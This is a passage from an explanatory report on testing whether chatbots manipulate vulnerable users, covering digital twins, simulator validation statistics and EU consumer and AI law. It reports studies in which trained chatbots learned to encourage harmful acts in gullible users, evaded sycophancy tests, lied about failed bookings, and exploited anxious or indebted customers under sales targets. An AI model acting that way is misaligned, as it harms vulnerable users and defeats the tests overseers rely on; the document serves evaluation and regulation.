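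### A validation test

A test of a human model should start from a randomised experiment like DeepMind's, and whoever runs the model should commit to its predictions before seeing the results. Real participants talk to either the suspect chatbot or a baseline one. Some versions of the chatbot should use only good arguments and others should do nothing persuasive, so a model that predicts strong reactions to everything will fail. The experiment should record actions as well as beliefs and compare how often real and simulated users push back under each version. Another group could receive the relevant facts and several days to decide, as a rough check on the model's predictions of what people would decide after reflection.

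For a population simulator, the evaluator compares the real average effect of each tactic $j$, $\Delta_j$, with the predicted effect, $\hat\Delta_j$:

$$\Delta_j=a+b\,\hat\Delta_j+\varepsilon_j$$

The last term is the remaining error. An accurate simulator has small errors, with $a$ close to 0 and $b$ close to 1. If a simulator makes every effect five times too large, $b$ is 0.2, even though its predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects. The evaluator could then multiply later predictions by 0.2, but only after checking that the same $b$ holds for tactics and outcomes not used to estimate it. The simulator should also predict better than a simple guess, such as the average effect of similar tactics in past experiments.

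An individual twin needs a different check, because nobody can observe how the same person responds to both chatbots. The twin can talk to both, so its two responses give a predicted effect for that participant. The evaluator can then group participants by predicted effect and compare the real effects across the groups. In this invented example, 2,000 people take part, and each purchase rate is based on 500 of them.

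| Twin's prediction | Bought after the pitch | Bought after the baseline | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitch would sway this person | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| It would not | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

These twins contain information about who is susceptible. If the effect had been about 13 points in both rows, they would contain none, even if they predicted purchases well. The evaluator should repeat the comparison with simulations built only from demographics, to see whether the detailed files add anything. The experiment also has to be large. With each rate based on 500 people, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is about 3.7 points, so the test would easily detect the 23-point difference here but could miss a five-point difference.

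Passing would still not settle an individual case. Suppose the teacher's twin predicts that the pitch would sway him, and he buys the policy after hearing it. Assuming the pitch deterred nobody, 15 of every 40 such buyers would have bought after the baseline conversation anyway, so the chance that the pitch made the difference for him is about 63%.

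## What average results miss when only a few users are vulnerable

A population simulator could correctly predict the average effect of every sales tactic and still not reveal that one of them works on a very small number of people. A user is vulnerable to a manipulative tactic if it works on them but fails on most others. For example, a grieving teacher may be swayed by a sentence about illness and ruined savings that the next fifty customers would ignore.

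### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a chatbot can learn to pick out vulnerable users without anyone intending it. The researchers further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on the approval of simulated users. Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if the user had clicked thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if the user had clicked thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

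In one setting, users came to the chatbot as if to a therapist, with problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. The chatbot also saw notes about each user's history and character. Users whose notes implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit, while users described as independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice. In one conversation, a pharmacist was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

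The chatbot did not need a description of the user as gullible. In another version, the two kinds of user differed only in their favourite colour, and it learned to encourage the ones who liked red. In a third, both kinds began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. (Half the users in these versions were vulnerable.)

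Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users two standard tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. It scored the same as the original model, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off its harmful replies. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out training conversations that another model classified as harmful worked better in some settings. But when the chatbot handled travel and restaurant bookings, filtering led it to stop lying about failed bookings and instead talk users out of booking.

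All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the vulnerability into them. The experiment therefore shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and there is now some evidence that one exists. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, and fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers mostly could not observe whether harm followed.

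Current models can also exploit vulnerable users without any such training if a business gives them a sales target. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models which of two options they would recommend to a customer, then instructed them to promote the other one. In one case, an airline passenger who was very short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts without a sales target, but when told to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead and gave the passenger's lack of money as the reason.

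Each customer's message had two versions that differed only in one sentence, which described the customer as, for example, anxious or calm. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they were told to, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Among the nine open-weight models, the sales target raised the rate of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who were not. GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the target option in no more than 2.1% of its replies, so the behaviour is avoidable. These customers were invented too, and the study did not measure whether real customers would have taken the advice.

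### Averages and sample sizes

Suppose a tactic raises the chance of buying an unneeded insurance policy by 60 percentage points for 2% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average chance rises by $0.02\times60=1.2$ points, the same as if the tactic had raised everyone's chance by 1.2 points. Among a million users, either effect would sell 12,000 extra policies, but in the first case all the extra sales would be within a group of 20,000 people.

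The average can even fall when a chatbot strongly influences vulnerable users. If a new version of the chatbot raised the vulnerable 2%'s chance of buying by 60 percentage points but lowered everyone else's by two points, the average would fall by 0.76 points. Judged only by the average, the new version would seem to be an improvement.

A 1.2-point rise would be hard to detect in an experiment on real people. If 10% of people buy after a neutral conversation, researchers would need about 10,300 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Akbulut and colleagues recruited slightly fewer people than one such group across all nine of their studies. If researchers already knew who was vulnerable, a dozen of those people in each group would be enough.

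Simulated users are cheaper, but the sample still has to include the right ones. The chance that a random sample of $n$ users contains at least one of the vulnerable 2% is

$$1-0.98^{\,n}$$

If one user in 50 is vulnerable, a random sample of ten users has an 18% chance of including at least one vulnerable user. That chance first reaches 95% with 149 users. If one user in 300 is vulnerable, a 95% chance takes 898 users. As a rule of thumb, the number of users needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the share who are vulnerable.

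A test can include a vulnerable user without the tester noticing, because one more sale among 149 users looks like any other. Simulation helps because a tester can put the same user through both conversations many times. In 20 runs of each, the vulnerable user would buy about 14 times after the sales pitch and twice after the neutral conversation. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap in any other user. But the tester has to compare results user by user to see it, and many evaluations report only a total.

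### When the simulator has too few extreme users

These sample sizes assume that vulnerable users are as common in the simulation as in reality. Simulated people vary less than real ones, which matters most at the extremes. Assume that vulnerability to a tactic follows a normal distribution and that the top 2% of people are at risk. The threshold is then 2.05 standard deviations above the average. If a simulator has the right average but only a fraction $r$ of the true spread, the share of its users above the threshold is

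$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.05}{r}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

| Spread compared with real people | Users at risk | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one | Average effect of the tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2% | 149 | 1.2 points |
| 0.87 | 0.9% | about 330 | 0.55 points |
| 0.70 | 0.17% | about 1,790 | 0.10 points |

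A simulator with 70% of the true spread would miss more than nine in ten of the vulnerable users. Park and colleagues found ratios of 0.87 for twins built from interviews and surveys and 0.70 for simulations built from demographics. Those ratios come from survey answers, and nobody has measured the spread of vulnerability to manipulation in either kind of simulation, so the table is only an illustration. Vulnerability also may not follow a normal distribution, since a bereavement can change a person's vulnerability within a day. Inflated effect sizes could push some simulated users back over the threshold, but these may not be the ones who match the vulnerable people.

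For some tactics, a simulator may contain no vulnerable users. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested did not reproduce the decoy effect. They showed a strong tendency to stick with a preselected option in a famous published test, but none in a newly designed test. The language model had probably learned the published result, and a new sales tactic would have no such result for it to learn.

### Reporting the worst-affected group

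Alongside the average effect, an evaluator can report the largest effect in any group, $\max_g \Delta_g$, where $\Delta_g$ is a tactic's average effect in group $g$. The evaluator has to choose the groups beforehand, and the result depends on that choice. If one in ten recently bereaved users is vulnerable, the average effect among the bereaved is six points. If the evaluator instead groups users by age, and vulnerability is equally common at every age, the average effect in each group is 1.2 points, the same as in the whole population.

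*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gives separate results for each simulated person, platform and stage of crisis. At the stage it calls ideation, general-purpose chatbots averaged 6.8 warning signs per conversation with an elderly widow and 2.5 with a young man. However, each combination had only ten conversations, and the worst of many such small groups will look bad partly by chance. If 30 groups all had a true failure rate of 50%, the chance that at least one failed in eight or more of its ten conversations would be over 80%. Running new conversations with the worst group would correct for this.

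*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test that compares simulated teenagers with simulated adults. It covers ten recent models and 809 desirable or harmful behaviours, such as encouraging users to reflect or flattering them too much. Each behaviour has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, which makes 48,540 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six messages. It is given a persona, a reason for seeking help and a hidden aim of making the chatbot fail. At set points it has to apply pressure, for instance by mentioning a deadline or objecting to the last reply. Another model then judges whether the behaviour occurred.

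The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the rest. On average, they did better on both measures with teenagers than with adults. But with teenagers they were 26.7 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps the user could try alone, and 20 points less likely to give emotional support without encouraging dependence. A single score for teenagers would have hidden both problems. However, each age group had only 30 conversations per behaviour, so the gaps amount to eight and six conversations. The researchers also picked these gaps out from many comparisons.

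Because the simulated users try to provoke failures, 53.1% is not an estimate of how often chatbots avoid harm in ordinary use. It is also unclear how much the provocation matters. In a smaller trial, 39.8% of conversations had a failure when the simulated users were instructed to seek out failures, compared with 35.9% when they were not, a difference that could be due to chance. ImpactBench is useful for finding bad behaviour and comparing models, but it cannot measure $\Delta_g$ because it scores what the chatbot does, not how the user changes. It also would not distinguish a grieving man who already has insurance from other adults.

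### Oversampling suspected vulnerabilities

If an evaluator suspects that grief or debt makes people vulnerable, the simulation can include a far larger share of grieving or indebted users than the population does. Suppose half of the simulated users are vulnerable to the tactic in the earlier example. The raw average effect would be 30 points, and weighting each group by its real share would return the average to 1.2. The evaluator needs a list of vulnerabilities to find the affected users, and needs to know how common each vulnerability is to estimate the effect on the population. Sharma and colleagues' figure of one in 300 is only a rough guide, because it comes from a single company's chatbot and leaves out anything users didn't disclose.

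In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated users with five psychological vulnerabilities, including depression, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder. They gave each user one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with something risky. Each of nine chatbots talked three times with all 30 resulting users. The chatbots' behaviour was more concerning with these users than with psychologically healthy simulated users who had the same aims.

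Chatbots' behavior also depended on the combination of a user's vulnerability and aim. They generally behaved best with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but not when those users wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. An evaluator who tested each vulnerability with only one aim could have missed this. The risk was highest when support that would help most people, such as validation, reinforced the user's problem. The insurance chatbot's sentence is a similar case because it was useful to the translator.

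Lists of vulnerabilities tend to cover harms that someone has already noticed. For example, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) builds its simulated users from 40 published sources about real people who developed or deepened delusions while talking to chatbots. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a test of chatbots' responses to people seeking mental health support, acknowledges that its ten personas cannot represent all such people.

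An evaluator's suspicions can also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues expected chatbots to exploit customers who said they did not understand a product, but the open-weight models exploited these customers less than they exploited customers who said they understood it. The researchers also trained programs to distinguish exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk. Programs trained on only three of the study's four vulnerabilities ranked an exploitative reply above an ordinary one 73% of the time when tested on the fourth. The figure was 84% for programs trained on the same number of replies covering all four.

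Studies of real people have not produced a reliable list of the traits that make someone vulnerable to manipulation. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 people talked repeatedly with language models about subjects such as climate change. The people most open to changing their opinions tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. They also had a greater "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy thinking hard, which few evaluators would have listed as a vulnerability.

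By contrast, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that neither trust in AI nor knowledge of it predicted who was persuaded, although a 15-minute lesson in how language models learn made people harder to persuade. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely as others to be deceived. The studies used different topics and measures, which may explain why their findings on trust differ. But an evaluator who oversampled trusting users could not be confident of finding the vulnerable ones. Opinions about climate change may also be a poor guide to who buys insurance out of grief.

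### Searching for the most affected user

A search could begin without any list. A program would generate a varied set of users, measure how much the tactic shifts each one, then alter the details of the most affected (their job, savings or recent losses) and test them again. The aim is to find

$$\max_{s\in S}\Delta(s)$$

where $\Delta(s)$ is the effect on a user with description $s$, and $S$ is the set of plausible users. The simulated users in ImpactBench and in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues already adapt what they say in order to provoke failures, but their profiles stay fixed. This search would vary the person as well.

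Before searching for vulnerable simulated users, the evaluator has to decide which effects count as harmful and which users are plausible. Without a limit on plausibility, the search could end with a user who buys every product mentioned to them. The search also tends to select users whose vulnerability the simulator exaggerates. If nobody were vulnerable but each estimated effect had a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the largest of 1,000 estimates would be about 32 points. Repeating the conversations would remove random errors, but not a consistent mistake about how bereaved people, for example, behave. Finding a vulnerable simulated user is therefore a reason to study similar real people, but it doesn't show how many there are.

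Researchers can also search real conversations, where the people are as varied as the chatbot's users. OpenAI has used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, then to consider whether ChatGPT had contributed. This method doesn't need a list of vulnerabilities, but it does need a visible sign of harm. The teacher might not have shown one, since buying the policy relieved his worry.

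*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model continues real conversations before its release, so that testers can estimate how often it will misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. For three recent OpenAI models, the estimated misbehaviour rates were on average within a factor of about three of the rates in actual use. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs at a rate of three in 100,000 conversations.

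This method keeps the rare users and the cues in their messages, which a simulator might lose. But the new model writes only one reply, and nobody answers it, so the test cannot show whether the reply would have changed the person's mind. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations also had at most two user messages, too few to reveal manipulation that builds up slowly. Measuring an effect on the user would require a human model to continue the conversation in the real person's place.

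### What an individual twin would add

A twin can contain a combination of circumstances that nobody thought to list. An evaluator might oversample grieving users, anxious users and users who already have insurance without ever creating an anxious, insured teacher who is grieving for a father who has just died. If the teacher's family complained, a twin of him could help identify which of these details mattered. A population simulator could then generate people with similar details and estimate how many other customers were at risk.

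A panel of twins could also reveal vulnerabilities that nobody had thought to list, but only among the kinds of people who agree to be interviewed. If the 1,052 participants in Park's study were typical of the population, about 21 of them would be in the most vulnerable 2%. If the twins' vulnerability varied only 87% as much as that of real people, about ten twins would cross the same threshold. Since there is little evidence that twins can predict who will be swayed, some of those ten might represent people who were never at risk.

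## Whether a definition should refer to a person, a type of person or an average person

A definition of manipulation has at least three uses. A regulator or a user's family may want to judge one past conversation, and a developer may want to test a chatbot before releasing it and to train it not to manipulate anyone. These uses call for different human models because each starts with different information about the person affected.

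### Three uses of a definition

Someone judging a past conversation knows who took part and what they wrote. To decide whether the insurance chatbot manipulated the teacher, a regulator has to estimate what this particular man would have done after a different conversation. The human model that fits this task is an individual twin. But his own account, his existing policy and the speed of the purchase are probably better evidence than a twin, because little research supports twins' predictions about influence.

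Before release, a product has no particular user to assess, so the developer has to predict its effects on future users. That calls for a population simulator with enough grieving, anxious and indebted users to reveal effects that an average would hide.

In training, the chatbot has to choose each reply using only the information it has at that point. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, plus any records the chatbot holds about the user, and let $\Delta_i(a)$ be the effect of reply $a$ on person $i$, compared with a baseline reply. A training penalty could then depend on the expected effect among all the people who might have produced $h$:

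$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_i(a)\mid h\right]$$

This is a model of a type of person, and the conversation defines the type. When the teacher first asks what a policy costs, $h$ fits thousands of customers, so the expected effect is close to the average. Once he has mentioned his father's death and his own heart, $h$ fits far fewer people, and the penalty for the sentence about ruined savings should be larger. A penalty based on the average over all users would not deter the chatbot from frightening bereaved people, while one based on the teacher's twin would punish it for facts it could not have learned.

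Errors in a human model also matter more in training than in testing, because training keeps rewarding the chatbot for any harmful reply whose effect the human model underestimates. In the recommender simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the larger of the human model's errors favoured the manipulative system.

### The case for the person

Manipulation happens to a particular person. The teacher was just as manipulated even though the same sentence gave the translator a useful fact, and an average of the two conversations would not describe what happened to either person.

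What a person would endorse also depends partly on their own standards. People disagree about how much haste, risk or debt is sensible, so an outsider who applies typical standards may condemn a choice that the person would defend after a month's thought. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation, where registering people by default greatly increases the number of donors because opting out takes effort. One donor might be glad of the default, while another might have a religious objection but never have noticed the option to opt out. Knowing what the typical donor thinks would not show what either of them would endorse.

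Sellers have also become better at treating customers as individuals. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (Zard, 2024) describes how the American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had said they were pregnant, then sent baby-product booklets to others who shopped in the same way. A company that chooses a message based on one customer's record has a weak case for insisting that a court judge the message by its effect on an average customer.

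### The case for types and averages

A rule should let people know in advance what it forbids. An insurer can check whether a sentence is true and whether it tends to frighten bereaved customers into buying, but not how it will affect a man who has told nobody about his father's death. If legality depended entirely on each customer's reaction, the same sentence would be lawful in one conversation and unlawful in the next, and the insurer would only find out afterwards.

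One objection to a definition that refers to a particular person is that the system often lacks information about whom it is addressing. Zard distinguishes contextual advertising, which uses information such as the content of a web page or the time of day, from personalised advertising, which uses data about the consumer. A contextual system cannot identify people in mourning, so it cannot spare them. But the objection gets weaker as a system gathers more information about its users, and a chatbot that stores months of conversation may have more information about a user than most of the user's friends do. The objection therefore supports a standard that depends on what information the system had or could have inferred, rather than one average for everybody.

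A definition that depends on a private model is also hard to contest. Suppose the teacher's twin declines the policy in the baseline conversation, but the insurer's expert uses a different language model to build another twin from the same interview, and that twin buys the policy. Nobody can hold the real baseline conversation now, so no observation would settle which twin is right. The insurer might not even be allowed to inspect the teacher's file, whereas anyone can repeat a test on a published set of types.

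Courts decide what a particular person would have done, such as whether a patient would have refused an operation if the surgeon had explained its risks. They rely on testimony and documents that both sides can examine. A digital twin's output is difficult to contest, which is a reason not to treat it as proof, but a much weaker reason to reject a definition that refers to the person.

Separating blame from manipulation resolves much of the disagreement. Whether the chatbot manipulated the teacher is a question about him, but any fine for the insurer should depend on what it knew, or should have foreseen, about customers like him.

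### A countdown shown to three shoppers

An online shop's AI assistant offers a coat at 30% off and shows a ten-minute countdown. The discount really does end when the countdown reaches zero. In the baseline, the shop offers the same discount but gives shoppers a week to decide. Each shopper's choice in the baseline is also a rough guide to what they would choose on reflection. The numbers below are invented and give the chance of buying.

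| Shopper | With the clock | With a week | Effect on this shopper | Average effect on the type | Type's share of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 0 points | 70% |
| Impulsive | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 20 points | 25% |
| In debt | 45% | 5% | 40 points | 30 points | 5% |

The impulsive shopper buys quickly and seldom regrets it, unlike most people of his type. The shopper in debt would put the coat on a credit card, and if she has a week to think she nearly always decides against it. An evaluator who counts the clock as manipulative when it adds at least ten points would reach these verdicts:

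| Standard | Careful | Impulsive | In debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | No | No | Yes |
| The type | No | Yes | Yes |
| The average of all customers | No | No | No |

Across all customers, the average effect is $0.70\times0+0.25\times20+0.05\times30=6.5$ points, so under the average standard the clock does not count as manipulating even the shopper in debt. This result depends on who else uses the shop. If half of the customers were impulsive and 45% careful, the average would be 11.5 points, and the clock would count as manipulating the careful shopper, whom it does not affect.

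The shop could also show the clock only to impulsive and indebted customers. It would gain the same number of sales, but the average effect among those who saw the clock would be $6.5/0.30$, or about 22 points. A standard based on an average effect therefore has to specify which people the average covers.

The standard based on types protects the shopper in debt, but it wrongly classifies the impulsive shopper as manipulated by the shop, even though he likes the coat he bought. The standard based on the person gives the right verdict for all three, but the assistant could have applied it only if it had some sign of the woman's debts, such as a request to pay in instalments because her card was full.

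The word "average" is also ambiguous, because the average response can differ from the response of an average person. The clock's average effect is 6.5 points, but a shopper with average finances and patience might ignore it. EU consumer law uses the average person's response.

### What an auditor can measure

A definition can refer to individuals even if an auditor can measure only groups. For example, doctors think of a side effect as harm to an individual patient, but a drug trial measures how much more common the side effect is among patients who took the drug than among those who didn't.

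Group results can even show how many individuals a tactic swayed. If a share $p_1$ of a group buys with the clock and a share $p_0$ buys with a week to decide, then $q$, the share who buy only because of the clock, must satisfy

$$p_1-p_0\;\le\; q\;\le\;\min(p_1,\,1-p_0)$$

Suppose 50% of impulsive shoppers buy when they see the clock and 30% buy when given a week to decide. The clock then swayed at least 20% of them into buying, and possibly as many as 50% if it also put others off. An auditor could report this without being able to name anyone who was swayed. The finding may justify ordering the shop to remove the clock, but it would not show who should get a refund.

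A regulator that treats a measurement of manipulation as its definition can overlook real cases. If manipulation meant a rise in a simulator's average, a chatbot that harmed only the vulnerable 2% of its users might not count as manipulative, even though the test had only failed to detect the manipulation. Defining manipulation by a count of manipulative cues, such as Google DeepMind's, carries the same risk. All three uses can share a definition that refers to the person, while each relies on the evidence available to it.

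### The average consumer in EU law

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which is still in force in the EU, a commercial practice is unfair if it breaches professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer it reaches. Material distortion means impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision so that they take one they "would not have taken otherwise". The test therefore compares decisions made with and without the practice, but the decisions are those of an imaginary person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect.

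If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the benchmark becomes the average member of that group. The same applies if the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose infirmity, age or credulity makes them especially vulnerable, and if the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The Directive also allows authorities to stop a practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader meant harm.

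Its preamble adds that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". Judges decide for themselves how the average consumer would typically react, and a simulator's estimate of 6.5 points would not bind them.

The Court of Justice examined this benchmark in November 2024, in a case that closely resembles the insurance chatbot and is described in Hinrichs and De Hert's *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (2025). When people came to sign for a loan, the Italian bank Compass Banca also offered them optional insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. Italy's competition authority found that customers generally saw the two as a single offer. It wanted a seven-day gap between the contracts, rejected the bank's alternative proposals as insufficient, and fined the bank €4.7 million. An Italian court then asked the Court of Justice whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect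 bounded rationality.

The Court answered that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions, but a risk of bias does not by itself make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably observant person. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently.

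According to *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the judgment, the Court did not consider the joint offer aggressive in itself, because framing a choice does not involve pressure. The Court left open whether the offer was misleading, and noted that loan applicants are normally in need and that they had little time to decide. It also allowed authorities to impose a cooling-off period on a trader whose practice they had found unfair, unless a less restrictive remedy would work as well. Such a period shows what customers choose after a week's thought, which a human model can only predict.

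The commentary argues that no realistic approximation of consumers, even one that uses AI, can settle how the average consumer reacts, because judges are really deciding how much protection consumers deserve. That seems right about the final decision, but a judge who assumes that reasonable people ignore a countdown should know if half of them don't. A validated population simulator could help establish that.

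Under the current Directive, the honest clock would probably be lawful. The careful shopper is close to the law's average consumer, and debt is not on the list of vulnerabilities that trigger the group test. If the shopper had told the assistant about her debts, a court could consider whether the shop had knowingly exploited a misfortune that impaired her judgement. But the rule on aggressive practices would still refer to the average consumer's freedom of choice.

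On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would keep most of the Directive's substance. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) confirms that the tests based on the average consumer and the average group member would remain. But according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the list of vulnerabilities would include misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Serious debt or a father's death could qualify. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age.

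The European consumer organisation BEUC had asked for more than the proposal offers. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends redefining the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online. The proposal's ban on harmful personalised pricing covers vulnerable consumers only if the trader knows of the vulnerability with reasonable certainty. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, traders would not have to process extra data to find out. This limits surveillance, but it also gives traders a reason to avoid learning which customers are vulnerable.

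### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to referring to an individual person. Article 5(1)(a), quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the "objective" or "effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of an individual or a group. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and the last of these seems to include severe debt.

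An authority can prove a case by showing either an "objective" or an "effect". It could establish an objective from design documents or a company's instructions to its chatbot, with little need for a human model. To establish an effect, it has to show what people would otherwise have done. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, so a company could not defend a chatbot merely by showing that it learned its tactics in training.

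The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret both bans but do not bind courts. They state that using AI to personalise advertisements is not manipulative in itself, so each case depends on the technique and the resulting harm. A countdown on a coat would rarely do significant harm, even to the shopper in debt, but one on a high-interest loan might.

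These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Legislators amended the Act in July 2026, and the summary in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* lists a new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material but no change to the rules on manipulation.

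### Definitions based on conduct

If the shop's clock were fake and restarted whenever it reached zero, a regulator could judge it unfair without knowing anything about the three shoppers. The Directive's blacklist already bans falsely claiming that an offer is about to end in order to rush a decision. The proposed replacement would list 52 practices as unfair in all cases, including ten examples of deceptive interface design, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). A conduct rule of this sort prohibits the fake clock even when the careful shopper ignores it. This is sensible as a rule for shops, though it is an odd test of whether the shop manipulated her.

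A blacklist still relies on a human model, because legislators have to judge which practices usually mislead people. But they make that judgment once, in public, rather than for each customer. The list, however, covers only the practices they thought of. Compass Banca's joint offer was not on it, so the judges had to use the average consumer as their standard again. A list also could not sensibly include the sentence about illness and ruined savings, because that sentence is true and helped the translator.

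Other conduct-based definitions depend on how the system works. Carroll and colleagues describe causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's actions, through facts about the user, to the system's reward. The system has an incentive to control anything on such a path. For the shop's assistant, one path runs from the clock to the shopper's sense of hurry and on to a sale. To draw this path, we need to know that hurry increases sales, but not by how much or in whom. But almost any sales system has a path like this. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system may never act on its incentive, and that a system without one could manipulate someone by chance.

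To find out whether a system acts on its incentives, an auditor can test whether it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If a shop's assistant shows customers a countdown clock, for example, the auditor could retrain it on simulated shoppers who ignore clocks. If it then dropped the clock and began to warn that stock was running low, this would suggest that it had used the clock to hurry shoppers. The test requires two human models, one that responds to clocks and one that ignores them, but both can be crude.

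Conduct may matter most in training. Carroll and colleagues discuss training a system as though its outputs could not influence certain parts of the user's state, such as beliefs or moods. The insurance chatbot's reward could depend on how much the teacher would have wanted the policy given his finances and state of mind before the conversation, so frightening him would not increase the reward. The chatbot might still frighten him by accident. It would also get no reward for telling the translator about the risk, because she did not want insurance until she learned of it.

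Conduct rules therefore work well as a minimum standard against lies, fake deadlines and hidden instructions to exploit people. They work least well when someone uses a true, ordinary statement to exploit a particular person, and these cases are also the hardest to judge without a human model.

An auditor may not need a simulation. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a court or regulator could require a business to provide evidence of how a practice affects consumers, and a refusal could count against the business. Many online shops already run experiments that show different pages to different customers. The results of such an experiment on the clock would be better evidence than any simulation, at least for the types of customer that the shop's records can distinguish.

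### A panel of consenting people

For unreleased products, an independent body could recruit several hundred people who agree to have twins built, with extra places for people who are in debt or recently bereaved. Each twin would talk to the suspect chatbot and a baseline one, and the body would publish the average effect for each type of person. Because the twins would represent indebted or grieving people in general, errors in predicting any one person's responses would matter less, as long as they cancelled out within each type.

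The panel has an advantage over invented personas because its members are real people. Some could take part in experiments with harmless products, which would show whether the twins of indebted people respond as indebted people do. Members could also look at what their twins had bought and object, although people are not always right about what they would do. A company that disputed a result could ask for a repeat on the same panel or challenge how the body had recruited it. The body would have to withhold some of the twins from developers to stop them from training their systems to pass.

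However, the errors might not cancel, because even twins built from rich data tend to react too strongly, and averaging over a panel doesn't correct an error that its members share. Volunteers may also be unusual. For example, a man who lies awake worrying about his heart may not want to talk about his life for two hours, and an ethics board might reject him even if he volunteered. People's grief and debts also change over time, so the body would have to interview them again or replace them.

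In a dispute about one past conversation, the panel could give only a starting estimate of how likely the pitch was to sway a bereaved buyer. Judging whether it swayed the teacher would still require evidence about him, such as what he told the chatbot and how quickly he bought.

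## Privacy risks of holding a twin of a person

The body running such a panel would hold files on several hundred people, some of them recruited because they are in debt or grieving. A regulator that built a twin of the teacher would also hold a file on him, which might contain a two-hour interview about his father's death, his sleepless nights and a quarrel with his headmaster.

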